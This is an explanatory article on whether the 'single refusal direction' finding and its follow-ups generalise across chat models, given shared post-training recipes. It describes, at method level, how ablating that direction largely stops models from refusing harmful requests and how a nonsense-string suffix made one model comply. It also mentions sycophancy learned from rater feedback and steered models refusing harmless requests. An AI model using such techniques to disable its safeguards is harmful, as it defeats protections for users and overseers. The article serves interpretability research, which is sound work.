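# Shared Post-Training Recipes and the Evidence from Replication Across Language Models

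## What does it mean for a finding to hold across language models?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and a chat model such as ChatGPT is one that its developer has trained further to answer users' messages. Researchers who study how chat models work internally cannot examine all of them, so they pick a few, mostly ones whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the same result appears in models from several companies, researchers tend to treat it as true of chat models in general. How strongly the evidence supports that conclusion depends on why the models share the result.

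Chat models decline many requests for help with harmful acts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that in each of thirteen chat models, one internal "direction" controls whether the model refuses. The models belong to five families from four developers: Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta. Any chat model that refuses may have to work this way, in which case a model trained by quite different methods would also have such a direction. But the four companies may instead have trained their models so similarly that the thirteen results are closer to a single result, and a model trained differently might have no such direction.

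### From base model to chat model

Training starts with next-token prediction. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the network until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, answered in two sentences.

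Post-training is all the training between those two models. Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example questions with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token. The loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and only the answers count toward the loss. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a second network, the reward model, on the comparisons. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The newest method also uses reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with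 an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right.

A developer's recipe is its particular sequence of these stages, together with the data, the safety policy and the conversation format. A network that continues text needs some signal for where the user's words stop and its own begin, so developers wrap every message in a chat template. The template's fixed marker tokens label the message as coming from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user or the assistant. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Lambert reproduces several templates, and their markers differ.

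### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the surrounding text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the network as the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but has very different vectors by the last layer. The intermediate numbers in these vectors are the model's activations.

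The activations at a given layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed mixture of those numbers, and points can lie different distances along it. For example, in three dimensions, take an activation h = (2, 0, 1) and a direction r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, so h extends 2 units along r. Subtracting 2r from h leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), which extends zero units along r. Researchers call this subtraction ablating the direction. Adding a positive multiple of r instead moves the activation further along r.

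The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept might correspond to a direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they describe some concepts. Evidence from many models supports the weak version, while the strong one has a good number of counterexamples. The survey also warns that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure in the model that affects refusal. So, strictly speaking, Arditi and colleagues showed thirteen times only that such a direction exists.

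### Four possible roots

Suppose several chat models share a trait. The trait could have at least four sources, and each leads to a different prediction about a model trained another way. The examples here are invented.

A trait can be a quirk of one model. For example, a chat model might recommend Delft whenever anyone asks about holidays because a fault in preparing its training text copied one travel page many thousands of times. The habit would disappear if the developer fixed the fault and trained the model again, and other companies' models would never have had it. A quirk can still look widespread if the model's weights are published, because anyone can adjust them a little and release the result under a new name. A study that happens to include five models derived this way would find the same habit in all five.

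Suppose four companies' chat models all end medical answers by advising the user to ask a pharmacist. Each company hired people to write example answers and gave them a style guide that included this advice. The habit comes from the training recipe, so a fifth company that used the same training methods with a different style guide would get a model without it. None of the five base models would have more than a slight tendency to give the advice. Anyone who tested only the four chat models would report the habit as a general fact about chat models. This mistake is false universality, in which a result looks general because the tested models share a cause that their developers could have chosen differently.

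Other traits would come from learning from human feedback itself. Suppose people of all kinds score an answer slightly higher when it opens by praising their question. Every model that learns from human approval would then drift toward praise, whoever the raters were and whatever their guidelines left out, but a model rewarded only by a program that checks sums would not.

Some traits would come from next-token prediction. Writers who promise five reasons usually give five, so a network might predict text better by keeping an internal count of the items still to come. If it does, the count should exist in the base model before any chat training, in every chat model that descends from it, and in a base model that someone else trained on different text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points to a real mechanism with this profile,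 the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Induction heads help with the training objective because repeating earlier sequences is a good way to guess the next token, and researchers have found them in models of many sizes.

A real trait can have more than one cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) uses metaphors to study the tendency of language models to produce the same few outputs. Fine-tuning a model on only the format of a metaphor, with none of the studied metaphors in the data, brought out the images it favours. Fine-tuning could also strongly amplify existing convergence, but under the same conditions it could not create it. Chat training therefore seems to set the strength of a preference that the base model already had. The evidence covers one kind of creative text, and it is only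 a hypothesis that the preferences come from pretraining, because how often an image occurred in the pretraining text did not by itself predict convergence.

A shared recipe can also explain a behaviour more fully than it explains the mechanism behind it. Developers decide which requests a chat model should refuse, so the recipe surely has a large influence on what the model refuses, but it might have much less on whether the model represents refusal as a direction. If networks trained on text represent many distinctions as directions anyway, training a model on any yes-or-no behaviour could produce one.

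### Where the objective ends and the recipe begins

The line between the feedback objective and the recipe is blurred, and a little mathematics helps to see where. The standard reward model assigns each answer a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a rater prefers A. Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. This objective is the same for every developer who uses the method, but the comparisons depend on each developer's choices. Lambert's account of how developers collect them covers who the raters are, the long instruction documents they work from, the layout of the screen, whether the scale allows a tie, and whether the person who wrote the question also judges the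 answers. Learning from human preferences is the objective, and every developer who has pursued it has relied on particular raters and instructions, which are part of the recipe.

Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow instructions, what the model learns depends on a document that a company could rewrite. If they mostly follow their own inclinations, other raters with other guides might well teach the same thing, at least where most people share those inclinations. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, looks like the second case. Lambert traces it to issues within the raters themselves that often lie outside the labelling criteria. That places it closer to the objective than the pharmacist line, though a group of raters with unusual manners could still shift it.

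Researchers who manipulate post-training face the same difficulty. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) treats a recipe as a combination of algorithm, training data, curation choices and output format, and acknowledges that comparing whole recipes does not by itself separate the effects of their parts. A difference between two recipes may therefore come from different objectives, or from different training data under the same objective.

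Next-token prediction has a milder version of the problem. Base models from different companies train largely on web text, and Barolo names Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, as one of the main sources. Common Crawl makes up 85.3 per cent of Dolma, an openly published pretraining collection. A trait that appears in every base model could therefore come from next-token prediction in general or from training on this particular text.

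### Universality

Interpretability researchers use the word "universality" for findings that recur across networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay about networks that recognise images. They proposed that features (directions that respond to some meaningful property of the input) and circuits (features connected by weights) form in analogous ways "across models and tasks", an idea earlier researchers had called convergent learning. Their best examples were detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, which they found in four networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found a couple of these low-level features in networks trained on the Places365 image collection instead of the usual ImageNet. They described their evidence as anecdotal, and noted that two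 features can be highly correlated without being the same. In their view, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features once and use it for every network. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

A finding can hold across language models even if their internal representations differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak universality (networks arrive at the same algorithms, in whatever internal form) from strong universality (the internal representations themselves converge), and finds less support for the strong form. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), small language models trained from different random starting points, but otherwise identically, learn features whose directions match only after a rotation of the space. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues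 found a separate direction in each of the thirteen models, and these directions have the same effect.

Trott calls sameness of effect functional correspondence and treats it as the minimum for claiming that two models share a mechanism. A stricter standard could also require that the components sit in similar places, emerge at similar moments in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space. Trott tested the first two on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia, a suite of openly documented base models, with nine random starting points each. The heads emerged after roughly two billion tokens in nearly every model, but their positions in the network varied considerably. This is about the easiest possible test, since every model learned from the same data, and Trott presents it as a lower bound. In *Universality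 of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab varied both the data and the starting point of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The variants differed in their output and grew more alike over training. Smith, Reddy and Schwab consider it still unproven that mechanisms are universal across data, scale and starting point.

A claim about chat models is narrower than the claim in *Zoom In* and needs different support. Curve detectors appeared in networks with different designs and, in some cases, different training images. These networks all learned to recognise what is in a photograph, so that shared task is a plausible cause. Thirteen chat models share next-token prediction, probably much of their web text, and an unknown amount of post-training, and any of these could be the cause. Looser statements of universality do not help to choose among these causes. *Mechanistic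 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines universality as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The refusal finding could confirm that claim even if shared post-training recipes produced the finding, because similar post-training data counts as similar data.

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. For chat models, the question should at least specify whether it concerns all networks that predict text, all that learn from human feedback, or all that were trained with recipes like the current ones. Trott adds that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of any large population, because research and commercial interests determine which models exist. Pythia is one of the few suites built to vary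 training in a controlled way, but its models are base models.

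## What was found about refusal, and in which models?

To find a direction that tracks refusal, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, public collections that researchers use to test the safety training of chat models. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The team ran 128 requests of each kind through the model and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. For each of these tokens, in every layer, they subtracted the average activation over the harmless requests from the average over the harmful ones. If the harmful average were (5, 1) and the harmless average were (2, 1), the difference would be (3, 0), a direction along which the two kinds of request differ on average.

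Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so the subtraction produces 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept one per model. They tested the candidates on 32 new requests of each kind and, among those that barely changed the model's answers to harmless requests, chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only represent the first word of a refusal.

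Adding the chosen direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. It called a request for a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Alignment type | Usual opening of a refusal |
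|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | fine-tuning | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | fine-tuning | "I'm sorry" |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | preference optimization | "I cannot" |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | preference optimization | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | preference optimization | "I cannot" |

The five families may represent fewer than five independent lineages. The direction was found under both alignment types, which are roughly supervised fine-tuning alone and supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The sample cannot separate the effect of alignment type from the effect of the chat template, because the six models aligned by fine-tuning alone are all Qwen or Yi models, and those two families use the same template. Finding the direction under both types is therefore weaker evidence than it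 seems that the training method does not matter much.

The thirteen results also differ. The chosen direction came from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. During selection, adding the direction to harmless requests gave Gemma 7B typical odds of about 900 to 1 that it would open with its usual refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the odds were barely better than even, though still enough to pass the test. Suppressing the direction affected Llama 2 much less when the model had its default system prompt, a passage of safety guidance. System prompts hardly changed the effect on Qwen, even when the researchers gave it Llama 2's prompt.

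### One set of instruments for every model

Arditi and colleagues measured all thirteen models with the same requests, list of refusal phrases, safety classifier and choice of token positions. This makes the results comparable, but any quirk in these shared methods would affect all thirteen results.

One of the harmful requests asks for a virus that destroys the data on a computer, while a typical harmless one asks for two benefits of going to college. They differ in whether a chat model should refuse, but also in topic and tone. A network that only represented whether a text was about crime would show a large difference between its average activations on the two sets. Arditi and colleagues screened their validation requests, dropping harmful ones that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Harm and refusal always went together in the remaining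 requests, so selecting a direction with them could not show whether it represented harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

To count refusals, they searched each answer for twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". All five families refuse in those words, but the search would miss refusals worded differently. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled fifty answers from a reasoning model by hand and found that a phrase list recognised only 36 per cent of the refusals, against 84 per cent for a safety classifier. A researcher who relied on the list could conclude that such a model seldom refuses and leave it out of the study, which would then include only models that refuse in the usual phrases.

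Arditi and colleagues knew that their list of refusal phrases was a crude measure, so they added the classifier Llama Guard 2, which labels an answer safe or unsafe. The two measures can disagree. One altered model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, politely corrected the user, which is a safe answer without a refusal phrase. Another opened with a refusal phrase and then gave the harmful content. Using both measures catches many such cases, but Llama Guard 2 has blind spots of its own, which would affect the results for every model in the sample. Meta developed both Llama Guard 2 and five of the thirteen models.

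In nine of the thirteen models, the best refusal direction came from the last template token. An ordinary chat model has to begin its answer immediately after that token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that such a model has no chance to deliberate, so the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" has to be settled at the boundary between prompt and reply. Almost any model that refuses in its opening words would therefore show different activations there for requests it will refuse and requests it will answer, whatever its developer's recipe. Arditi and colleagues did check that they had found more than a preference for certain words. After they suppressed the direction in Llama 3 8B, the model could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to.

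Finally, the search scored each candidate direction separately and returned only the best one for each model, so it could not have shown that a model has more than one. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as more an existence proof than a study of how best to extract the direction.

### Three claims and who has tested them

The phrase "refusal is mediated by a single direction" combines three claims of different strength. The first is that some direction in a model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is that moving the activations along this direction changes whether the model refuses. The third is that one direction is enough to account for refusal.

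Two papers test these claims on ordinary chat models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals due to safety rules. Papers by Yamaguchi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues extend the tests to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

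| Paper | Models | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B | all three |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and retrained to refuse; also Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B | separation in all eight; influence in the three retrained models |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | influence and sufficiency |
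| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | influence and sufficiency |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were already in the 2024 sample. Most of the others are newer members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the two DeepSeek models started from Llama and Qwen weights. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is the only model from outside those families.

### Separation, and the control for shared wording

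The claim that harmful and harmless requests can be separated is the easiest of the three to confirm, because the two sets differ in many ways. It holds even in base models. A more informative test would match the requests so that little differs between the sets except whether the model should refuse.

Son and colleagues built such a test from 213 groups of four questions. In each group, one question is unanswerable, such as a request for the phone number of a character in a novel. A matching question is unsafe to answer, such as a request for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building. The other two are controls with almost the same wording that a model should answer. In this example, the first control asks for the number of the Library of Congress, and the second asks for the number of the building's management office.

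Son and colleagues worried that the two kinds of refusal might look alike inside a model only because the questions share a template, meaning a sentence pattern such as "How can I find the phone number for ..." rather than a chat template. They compared the activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was 0.898 between the two kinds of refusal and 0.938 between the two kinds of control. The controls were also more alike than the refusals in every layer of all six main models. Son and colleagues conclude that shared wording does not explain the similarity between the refusals.

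This inference looks wrong. They reason that if shared wording alone were responsible, the controls, which have the same wording, should be at least as similar as the refusals. The controls were more similar, as the shared-wording explanation predicts. The result therefore cannot rule out that explanation, though it does not show that wording is responsible.

Son and colleagues' better safeguard is to subtract the activations for the management office question from those for the neighbour question. This cancels most of what the shared sentence pattern contributes and leaves the difference between a question the model refuses and one it answers. They averaged these differences separately for ignorance refusals and safety refusals. At the layer where the two averages agreed best, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six main models. It was 0.78 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.72 in Gemma 3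 12B. Ignorance refusals and safety refusals therefore share much of a direction in models up to 2026, though their grounds differ.

The controls have a remaining weakness. In the phone-number example, both refused questions are about an individual and both controls are about an institution. Subtracting the controls does not remove this difference, which would make the two averages point the same way even if refusal had nothing to do with it. The instructions for generating the controls encouraged this pattern by recommending public institutions as the substitute for both kinds of question. However, a second set of 125 matched questions, adapted from an existing test of needless refusals, gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B, close to the first set's 0.78.

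The filtering also favours agreement. Son and colleagues started with 269 clean groups and removed 56, keeping only those in which all six main models refused both refusal questions and answered both controls. This makes sense for studying refusals that certainly occurred, but it means the analysis included only groups on which the models agreed about what to refuse.

### What happens when researchers add a direction

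The claim that these directions influence refusal has held up best. Joad and colleagues studied eleven kinds of prompt, including requests for help with crimes, requests for hate speech or professional advice, questions that treat the model as a human being, incomplete questions, and harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. For each kind, they computed a direction as Arditi and colleagues had, then added it to the activations of three models. They tested the models on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused exactly half of each group. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the altered model refused at least 88 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 85 per cent of the benign ones.

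Both exceptions involve the direction for incomplete questions. With that direction, Llama 3 8B refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts, and Qwen 7B refused 50 per cent, no more than without any intervention. In Gemma 2 9B, it worked about as well as the other directions.

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act on a single control that turns refusal up or down. But at the strengths they report, the models refused almost everything, so there was little room for differences between directions to appear. Their tests at weaker strengths are therefore better evidence for the conclusion. In those tests, harmful and benign refusals also rose together, although directions for refusals unrelated to safety took somewhat longer to reach their full effect.

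When Son and colleagues added their directions on questions that models normally answer, refusals rose sharply in the retrained Llama, moderately in the retrained Qwen and only a little in the retrained Gemma. The component specific to ignorance produced refusals about missing information, while the component specific to safety produced refusals about rules and privacy.

### One direction or several

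Joad and colleagues found that their eleven directions differed widely. In Gemma 2 9B the typical similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. A toy model shows how such different directions can have the same effect. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, a and b, and the network refuses whenever 3a + 4b is greater than 10. A harmless request at (1, 1) scores 7, so the network answers it. Adding 2 to a raises the score to 13, and adding 1 to b raises it to 11, so either change produces a refusal. Now take a harmful request at (2, 2), which scores 14. Setting a to zero lowers the score to 8, and setting b to zero lowers it to 6, so either change prevents the refusal. Directions a and b are at right angles, yet each passes both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used to call their direction necessary and sufficient. Passing those tests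 therefore shows that a direction controls refusal, but not how many others do.

Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found that multiple independent directions can each mediate refusal and together form what the paper calls concept cones. That result contradicts the sufficiency claim only if the claim means that only one direction mediates refusal. It is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' existence claim.

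The evidence is against one direction covering every kind of refusal. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests they had refused for other reasons, such as missing information or lack of a human body. They also tested the direction for each of the eleven kinds of refusal on one shared pool of refused requests. Most of these directions stopped only a small share of the refusals, but a direction computed from all eleven kinds together stopped most of them in all three models. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a large common component, but that the direction a study extracts depends on the requests it uses. Arditi and colleagues used only safety requests, so they could not have found the directions for other kinds of refusal.

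Joad and colleagues write that suppressing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, yet on the shared pool it stopped only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. These findings are hard to reconcile if safety requests made up much of that pool.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, a small set of features appeared across all the kinds of refusal, while a larger set, including features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few kinds. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of shared and specialised features.

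Son and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained a simple classifier on activations to tell safety refusals from their controls, and it was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time when applied to ignorance refusals. A classifier trained on ignorance refusals was right only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. This asymmetry was present before the researchers retrained the models and remained when they reversed the order of the retraining. It also appeared in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3.

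Another objection is that a model may represent "this request is harmful" separately from "I will refuse". Yang and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025) for finding that models encode the two separately, and Joad and colleagues cite Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found separate sets of features for them. When Arditi and colleagues added a nonsense string to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B complied, and its activations along their direction fell to the level of harmless requests. They discuss earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that a model's representation of harm hardly changes under such attacks. If both observations are right, the direction is closer to refusal than to harm. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one small model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

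Joad and colleagues found their pattern in three models with different vocabularies and training text, and they take this as a sign that it comes from the structure of aligned models in general. Elsewhere in the paper, they decline to assume that it would persist in systems with substantially different alignment training. Their three models cannot settle whether the pattern is that general, because the models come from families that had already given similar results.

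### Reasoning models

Reasoning models allow a new test of the sufficiency claim, because whether they refuse can be settled at any point in their chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four of them 1,946 prompts, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. For each prompt, each model wrote five chains of thought and five answers per chain. If all five answers after one chain are refusals and all five after another comply, the outcome varies between chains but not within them. Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the variation in all four models, so the written reasoning has a causal role in refusal.

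They then extracted a refusal direction from each model and found that it influences refusal in all four, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Suppressing the direction typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 per cent. In the 2024 sample, the corresponding drop was mostly too small to distinguish from noise, although scores did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The refusal direction is therefore harder to separate from the rest of what the model does in reasoning models. Arditi, one of the researchers behind the original finding, is a co-author of the paper reporting these limits.

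Yang and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the same four models, with requests from the collections Arditi and colleagues had used. The direction influenced refusal there too, but part of the refusal came from the written reasoning, which could counteract the intervention. The direction had its usual strength only when it could also shape the reasoning. This result comes from one model, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. Together with the earlier four-model study, it suggests that the influence claim extends to reasoning models but the sufficiency claim, at least in its simple form, does not.

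The reasoning models also differ in how early their reasoning determines whether they refuse, and the difference matches how they were trained. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts where the outcome depended on the chain of thought. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate about 800,000 samples from the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided the outcome, and sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason explicitly about its safety policy, the outcome emerged more gradually. Because the two models also differ in size and architecture, this comparison cannot show that training caused the difference.

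Yamaguchi and colleagues also took opening sentences from the Llama-based DeepSeek model and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continue from them. Sentences that led to refusal in one model mostly led to refusal in the other, although the first was built on a Meta model and the second on an Alibaba model. If models were classified by their starting weights, this would count as a replication across two families. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, which generated the text they were trained on.

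## How alike are the labs' post-training methods?

Whether the thirteen refusal results count as thirteen separate confirmations depends partly on how similarly the developers trained their models. The developers' technical reports show how closely the methods match, but they describe the order of the training stages in much more detail than the data, and the data probably matters more for refusal.

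### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

Most histories of post-training start with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a method that earlier researchers had used for summarising text to the tasks OpenAI's customers gave GPT-3. Contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict them. Contractors also ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) made answers with high reward-model scores more likely, while a penalty kept the model close to its supervised version.

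InstructGPT involved little deliberate refusal training. The team prioritized helpfulness during training even when a request looked harmful, because any other rule would have required design decisions they preferred to leave for later. The refusals that Arditi and colleagues studied therefore come from a later addition to this recipe, which developers could have designed in many ways.

Meta released Llama 2 Chat in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers kept all three of OpenAI's steps but changed the data and some of the methods. For the supervised stage, they started with public instruction data, then set aside millions of outside examples and used 27,540 from their own annotation vendors. They collected over a million comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. They repeated the last step to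 produce five successive versions, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers along the way. Besides PPO, they used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest.

The inheritance is easiest to see in the formula for training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI minimised the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. For Llama 2, Meta used the same formula but subtracted a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin when the rater had marked a strong preference. With an illustrative margin of 1, the same pair gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.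 For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew, returning to OpenAI's formula.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, raters compared answers, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt. The reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaced PPO. DPO adjusts the chat model directly, without using the reward model, so that the preferred answer in each recorded comparison becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. By this point, models had written most of the training data, and much of it came from earlier versions of Llama 3.

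Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's open counterpart. Its data came partly from public sources and partly from models, and it targeted a list of core skills that included safety (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The recipe is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning against automatic checks. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, recalled in a recorded conversation with a colleague (Interconnects, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*) that the team was trying to beat Llama 3's post-training but lacked an organisation large enough to copy its complexity.

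### The standard pipeline of 2024

In a 2024 issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert compared how Meta, Nvidia and Apple described the post-training of their latest models. He concluded that a new default recipe had replaced InstructGPT's, and remarked that it was rare to see "so much alignment in methodologies across industry". In all three, models now wrote many of the example answers, reward models filtered those answers, and the developer repeated the whole process. Meta ran six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia ran four for Nemotron 340B. Lambert judged Apple's rejection sampling very similar to Meta's.

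The companies' methods still differed. Nvidia replaced much of the human preference data with comparisons made by models. Lambert estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on human preference data. Meta used DPO, Nvidia used a version of DPO weighted by its reward model, and Apple used its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which built on work by Cohere. Apple also chose the mixture of its supervised data by changing the share of each component and measuring the effect on benchmarks. Lambert thought that differences between algorithms mattered little and mostly reflected engineering convenience.

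His comparison rests on what a few companies chose to publish, and it covers the order of the training steps. He noted that the companies' diagrams leave out the data, although he considered data filtering the most important part of training. *Tulu 3* reported that, as of 20 November 2024, no model in the top fifty of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers, had released its post-training data. So it is fairly well established that these companies used similar pipelines, but not that they trained on similar data.

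### DeepSeek-R1 and the specialist models

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, argue that post-training recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before. They trace the change to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero to reason at length by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised stage. It used R1-Zero's outputs to help build a small set of examples and fine-tuned the base model on them. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, collected the best of the resulting answers for another supervised stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The main training signal was now an automatic check on whether an answer was correct. DPO disappeared from most leading recipes around this time.

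R1 kept rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning from the older recipes, but for a different purpose. InstructGPT's supervised stage trained the model to behave as an assistant, while R1's mainly prepared the model for reinforcement learning and consolidated the results of that training.

In the newest pattern, a developer trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and search, then combines them into one general model. Lambert and Timbers call the combining step multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model (the student) writes its own answer to a prompt, and training compares its next-token probabilities with those of the relevant specialist (the teacher) at every token.

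A small calculation shows how this would work for refusal. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the student is equally likely to open with "Sorry" or "Sure", while the teacher gives those words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The training loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, weighted by how likely the student is to write each word:

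0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51.

The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher. In practice, developers score only the word the student actually wrote. Lambert's *Lecture 7* defines the score as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Here "Sorry" scores +0.59 and "Sure" scores −1.61, so the student learns from every word rather than from a single score for the whole answer.

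Several developers adopted this method in 2026, but others did not:

| Model | Developer | Main stages after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 | Xiaomi | fine-tuning; about six specialists; on-policy distillation into one model |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | more than ten specialists; on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | fine-tuning; more than ten specialists; two rounds of on-policy distillation |
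| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | three specialists; fine-tuning on their written reasoning; a final run of reinforcement learning |
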